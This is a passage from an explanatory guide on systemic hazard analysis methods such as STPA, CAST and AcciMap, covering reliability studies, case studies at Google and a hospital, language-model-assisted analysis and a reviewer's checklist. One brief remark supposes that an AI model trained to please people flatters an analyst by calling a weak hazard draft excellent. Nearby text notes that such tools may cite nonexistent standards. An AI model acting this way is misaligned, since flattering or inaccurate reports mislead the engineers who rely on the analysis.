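The MCC depends on how many risks the analyst correctly left out, which nobody knows. If the experts and the analyst in the example had chosen from a catalogue of 100 possible risks, there would be 48 correct rejections and the MCC would be 0.27. With a catalogue of 1,000, there would be 948 correct rejections and the MCC would be 0.50, although neither person's list would have changed. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted correct rejections in a similar way.

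### Why matching experts is not prediction

A high hit rate against an expert list shows that the analyst agrees with the experts, who may also have missed risks. In the validity test of Net-HARMS, Dallat and colleagues compared participants' lists with a reference analysis. Dallat and Salmon, who both helped invent the method, wrote that analysis, and subject specialists reviewed it. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether people can learn to use Net-HARMS as its inventors do, but it can't show whether the listed risks lead to accidents.

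To test an analysis's predictions, a company could save a dated list of them before a release, record what went wrong afterwards, and ask people who had not seen the analysis being done to compare the two. However, if the company acts on the list, it may prevent the accidents that would have confirmed it. For example, if it adds tests for dangerous plans, it may never release a version that endorses them, and the original warning will look like a false alarm.

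Near misses can partly solve this problem. If the new tests stop a candidate that endorses dangerous plans, the analysts were right that such a candidate could arise. They still don't know whether it would have hurt anyone, and serious accidents are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence about most of the list.

### How the methods did in tests

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA, EAST with broken links and Net-HARMS. Three groups of participants used the methods twice. The researchers measured reliability by comparing each person's results with their earlier ones, and validity by comparing the results with a reference analysis. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically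 significant.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that a structured method would make individual skill unimportant. It also measures how consistently people agree with themselves, which should be easier than agreeing with a colleague. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, but it gives a company no reason to choose STPA for more consistent results.

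McCormack, Read and colleagues, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, added FRAM to the same three methods and compared all four with a benchmark. STPA scored best, but only one analyst applied each method, so the result may reflect the analyst as much as the method.

A related test of accident investigation methods, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), covered agreement between different people as well. It compared AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that assigns contributing factors to a network of tasks. Thirty safety and human factors practitioners completed the study. For each method, they heard an introduction, practised for half an hour on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, and then worked alone for an hour on the fatal Uber collision. Four weeks later they did it all again. Here are the typical hit rates,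 meaning the share of one analysis that appeared in another:

| Comparison | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Different people | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

(The upper row gives means and the lower row medians.)

The researchers regarded 0.8 as acceptable, and all the methods scored well below that. CAST scored significantly higher than the others for agreement between different people. Its score for different people is slightly higher than its score for the same person. This looks odd, but the lower row covers only ten of the more experienced participants, after their second round of training. An earlier comparison by Goncalves Filho and colleagues, based on four analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, also found more agreement with CAST (65 per cent) than with AcciMap (38 per cent).

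With AcciMap, different people placed contributing factors at the same level with a hit rate of 0.57, but the hit rate for drawing the same arrows between factors was only 0.27. The arrows show what led to what, so two investigators could fill in similar boxes and still give the company different explanations of the accident. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the arrows than on the boxes.

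The researchers gave participants all the contributing factors (37 for AcciMap, 35 for AcciNet and 17 for CAST), as well as CAST's control structure. This isolated the effect of the methods, but in a real investigation people also have to decide what belongs in the diagram, so they have more to disagree about. On the other hand, most participants were new to the methods, and people with months of practice might do better than people with a morning's training.

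One remedy for unreliable individuals is to use several. In the Net-HARMS test, individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when Dallat and colleagues pooled each group's results. A calculation shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose that three analysts each find 45 per cent of the experts' 40 risks, independently of one another:

Pooled hit rate = 1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83

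Together, the three analysts find about 33 of the 40 risks. But if each also contributes 12 false alarms that the others don't, the pooled results contain 36 false alarms, and precision falls from 0.60 to about 0.48. According to the 2023 study, combining unreliable analyses increases false alarms as well as hits. After pooling their results, the analysts therefore have to meet and decide which entries to keep.

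### Comparisons with older methods

The strongest claims for STPA over older methods come from its developers. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas refer to many comparisons with fault trees, FMECA (a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are) and similar techniques. They report that STPA finds more ways for losses to occur and takes less time and money.

Finding more scenarios doesn't prove that a method is better, because a longer list may just contain more false alarms. A controlled comparison would assign analysts to methods at random, give each group the same training and time, and have judges assess the results without knowing which method produced them. The order of analyses also matters, because a team that does an FMEA and then an STPA of the same system will know the system better the second time.

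Researchers at the University of Queensland compared two traditional methods with two systemic ones, including STPA. They used three cases from mining: people working around self-driving haul trucks, automated coal cutting, and remote control of processing plants. Each case had a one-day workshop with eight or nine people from the industry. After examining what the workshops produced and surveying the participants, they concluded that no method was effective alone.

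This evidence is useful because the participants might have to use the methods at work. But a day is very little time to learn STPA, and a survey shows what participants thought of a method, not which hazards they missed. Together with the image-generator study, the survey supports the fairly modest conclusion that STPA finds some problems that a component-based method tends to miss. That is a reason to add STPA, but not to stop using FMEA on parts that can break.

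Comparing one STPA with another is also difficult. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, count seven earlier publications that applied STPA to radiotherapy. They consider direct comparison inappropriate, even with the studies most like their own, because differences in how analysts draw the control structure affect the rest of the analysis.

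### What Google and a hospital spent and gained

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, describe how the engineers who keep Google's services running adopted STAMP, STPA and CAST. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which urges AI companies to use STPA, repeats the estimate that Google's pilot could have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate is a judgement about what would have happened, and it doesn't show what the same engineers would have found in five months of ordinary design review.

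Google's account of its training, *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, is more convincing because it reports a failure. Google found that workshop participants made a solid start but could not learn to draw a useful control structure in two days. They had particular trouble deciding how much detail to include, and they needed practice and expert guidance to become skilled. The trainers also noticed that new teams often discovered missing feedback as soon as they drew the diagram, because software developers usually design a system's commands with care but spend less time on the feedback. A company could therefore benefit from a first sketch, long before it finishes an analysis.

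Hindmarsh and colleagues give a fuller account of the work an STPA takes. They studied a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam during treatment to follow a tumour as the patient breathes or moves. A large public hospital had recently installed two of them. Four medical physicists from outside the department led the analysis, working mainly with two physicists and two radiation therapists who used the machines.

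| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Parts of the system in the control structure | 12 |
| Control actions | 21 |
| Unsafe control actions | 108 |
| Causal scenarios | 595 |
| Scenarios chosen for detailed work | 61 |

In one of the unsafe control actions, the therapist doesn't enter tracking settings when loading a treatment plan. In one scenario, the therapist believes the default settings are suitable; in another, a colleague worked out better settings for this patient but recorded them in the wrong place.

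Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for a similar analysis, or about 20 to 25 minutes per scenario. The time their own analysis took is a poor guide, because the leading team had done only one STPA before and they changed software halfway through. Drawing the control structure and writing the scenarios took the most time.

The researchers conclude that they used STPA effectively. Their evidence is a list of eight follow-up actions, such as writing guidance for the therapists and testing how much the settings affect tracking. These seem sensible, but they were still plans, and the study doesn't measure whether treatment errors became less common. The manufacturer had already acknowledged the hospital staff's main concern, the tracking settings, as a risk in the machine's manual. That makes the finding more credible, but it also means the staff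 could have learned of the problem from the manual.

### Language models as assistants

Much of the work in STPA is repetitive, so a language model is an obvious tool to help with it. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Each control action has four types of unsafe action, and each of those has four types of scenario, so the analysts could have to write 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios.

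In the software, people still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o then receives an image of the diagram and the lists of losses and hazards, and drafts unsafe control actions and scenarios, 50 at a time in the experiments. It also suggests which hazard or loss each entry belongs to. An engineer rejects entries that are invented or irrelevant to the system and adds any that are missing.

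Raeisdanaei and colleagues report a high degree of accuracy for GPT-4o. Two earlier studies found that about half or less of the models' output was correct, and another found the results unreliable without human intervention. Newer models may well do better. But the share of entries that an engineer accepts measures precision and doesn't measure how much the model left out. The test case also came from the STPA handbook, which is freely available online, so the example and its answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. A system with no published analysis would be a harder test.

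They also suggest that a model could help engineers overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that a design is safe. It might, but an engineer who starts with 50 plausible entries may focus on correcting them and not think of any that are missing. It would be safer for the engineer to write a list first and then compare it with the model's.

Tetteh and colleagues describe the errors to expect from a tool without safeguards. Such a tool may cite a safety standard that doesn't apply or doesn't exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". It may also present one model's answer with confidence and keep no record of the prompt that produced it.

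For every control action, their own tool creates a space for each of the four types of unsafe action, and the model must either fill the space or explain why that type doesn't apply. The tool also checks automatically for vague wording, overconfidence, unverified standards and missing links. If any check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block.

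These checks improve the form of an analysis more than its content. The model also drafts the control structure. If it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no spaces for that controller's actions, and the finished form still looks complete. The researchers also wrote 21 rules for the model, which raised its average safety score on 20 adversarial prompts from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. This shows that specific rules can make the tool more careful, but not that it finds more real hazards.

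The quality of an analysis also depends on the choice of model. When the researchers had the tool analyse itself, a pair of advanced models rediscovered 18 of the 21 rules and all eight rules for the surrounding software. A weaker pair found 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. A company that switches to a cheaper model should therefore check the quality of its analyses again.

Tetteh and colleagues also report that one version of their instructions seemed to raise coverage of the rules to 100%, but the gain disappeared when they repeated the test with settings that removed randomness. A language model acting as a judge agreed only modestly with their automatic scanner, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Checking one model with another is therefore not a substitute for review by a person who knows the system.

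In the release example, if the company used its own assistant to analyse the assistant's release, the model that drafted the hazards would have the same training as the model under analysis. An assistant that has learned to please people might also tell the analyst that a weak draft is excellent.

### Objections and replies

Critics of STPA object that without probabilities a company can't tell which problem to fix first. Hindmarsh and colleagues accept this as an inherent limitation, since STPA considers neither the likelihood nor the severity of a scenario. Defenders reply that probabilities for software and human decisions would often be guesses, and that some losses are unacceptable however rarely they occur. Snover gives losses of data privacy and data integrity as examples in Google's recorded conversation *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

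The reply is right about false precision, but a company that can afford only two of ten fixes still has to choose. It can often do so with a rough threshold instead of an estimate. Suppose that the doctors' review of conversations costs $200,000 a year, and that the company would willingly spend $5 million to prevent one serious injury. (Both figures are made up.)

5,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 25

The review is worth its cost if it prevents at least one such injury every 25 years. With millions of health conversations a year, the staff could reasonably agree that it would prevent that many, even if their estimates of the rate differed tenfold.

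Completeness is harder to check, because no analyst can show that they have found every way a system can have a loss. In slides for a 2025 talk, published by USENIX (2025), a Google engineer described STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". That may be the aim, but even Leveson and Thomas claim completeness only for the four types of unsafe control action, not for the specific actions an analyst lists.

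Analysts can at least estimate how much they have missed. In the earlier example, the second analyst found 12 of the first analyst's 30 risks, or 40 per cent. If that analyst finds 40 per cent of all risks, then the 25 on their list suggest a total of about 62:

30 × 25 ÷ 12 = 62.5

The two analysts found 43 risks between them, so about 20 may still be missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It assumes that the analysts work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. In practice, people with similar training overlook similar risks, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. Entries that aren't real risks can make the estimate too high. A small overlap is a good reason to keep looking, but a large one doesn't prove that the list is complete.

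The third common complaint is that systemic methods produce long lists that nobody acts on. The hospital staff rated 440 of their 595 scenarios uninteresting. Many of these described dangers that the department's existing checks already covered, because the analysts had deliberately ignored those checks when they wrote the scenarios. Ignoring the checks makes the list look more alarming than it is, but it also lets a team use the full list to find out whether its checks work and which ones are unnecessary.

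The staff chose scenarios that were new, specific to the tracking system, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks. This kept the work manageable, but the chosen scenarios were not necessarily the most dangerous. A trusted check may have stopped working, as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict, and a scenario that relied on it would still get a low rating. It would be better to sort scenarios first by the severity of the loss and then by how good the evidence is that an existing check works. Hindmarsh and colleagues mention severity as an alternative criterion.

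They also advise analysts to include only unacceptable losses, because the hazard of "mental distress to patients or staff" had added many minor scenarios. This is good advice for a radiotherapy machine, but mental distress may be one of the most serious harms a chat assistant can cause, and removing it to shorten the list would defeat the purpose of the analysis.

A shorter list won't help if nobody has the authority to act on it. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* describes reports that practitioners don't use the methods researchers consider the best available. The 2022 interviews suggest that one reason is that companies rewarded product teams for launching. A company can test its commitment by counting how many requirements from its last analysis have an owner, a deadline and evidence of completion.

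### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use this checklist on an analysis made with any of the methods. Each warning sign is a reason to ask the analysts for more evidence, but doesn't prove that the analysis is wrong.

| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whose losses does it cover? | The names or roles of the people who wrote the list of losses | Nobody who could be harmed had a say |
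| Does the diagram match the real work? | Corrections from people who do the work, and evidence that feedback arrives | The analyst used only written policies |
| Did several people analyse the system separately? | Their original lists, the overlap and the rule for matching entries | There is one list and no record of disagreement |
| Does it cover danger without a breakdown? | A scenario in which every part works as specified | Every entry begins with something failing |
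| Does it explain how harm occurs? | A path from each requirement back to a loss | Entries such as "poor communication" with no consequence |
| What does it leave out? | A list of exclusions and assumptions | The analysts call it comprehensive |
| Why did the analysts set some entries aside? | The severity of each, and a recent test of any check that covers it | The only reason is that "we already have a process for that" |
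| Where do the numbers come from? | The data behind each rate or rating | A new system has a "low" likelihood because nothing has happened yet |
| What did a language model write? | The model, its version, the prompts and the entries that people rejected | Nobody has checked the standards it cites |
| Who will act on the findings? | A person with authority, a deadline and a way to confirm the result | The owner is "the team" |
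| When does it go out of date? | A list of changes that require a new analysis | The document has no date or version of the system |
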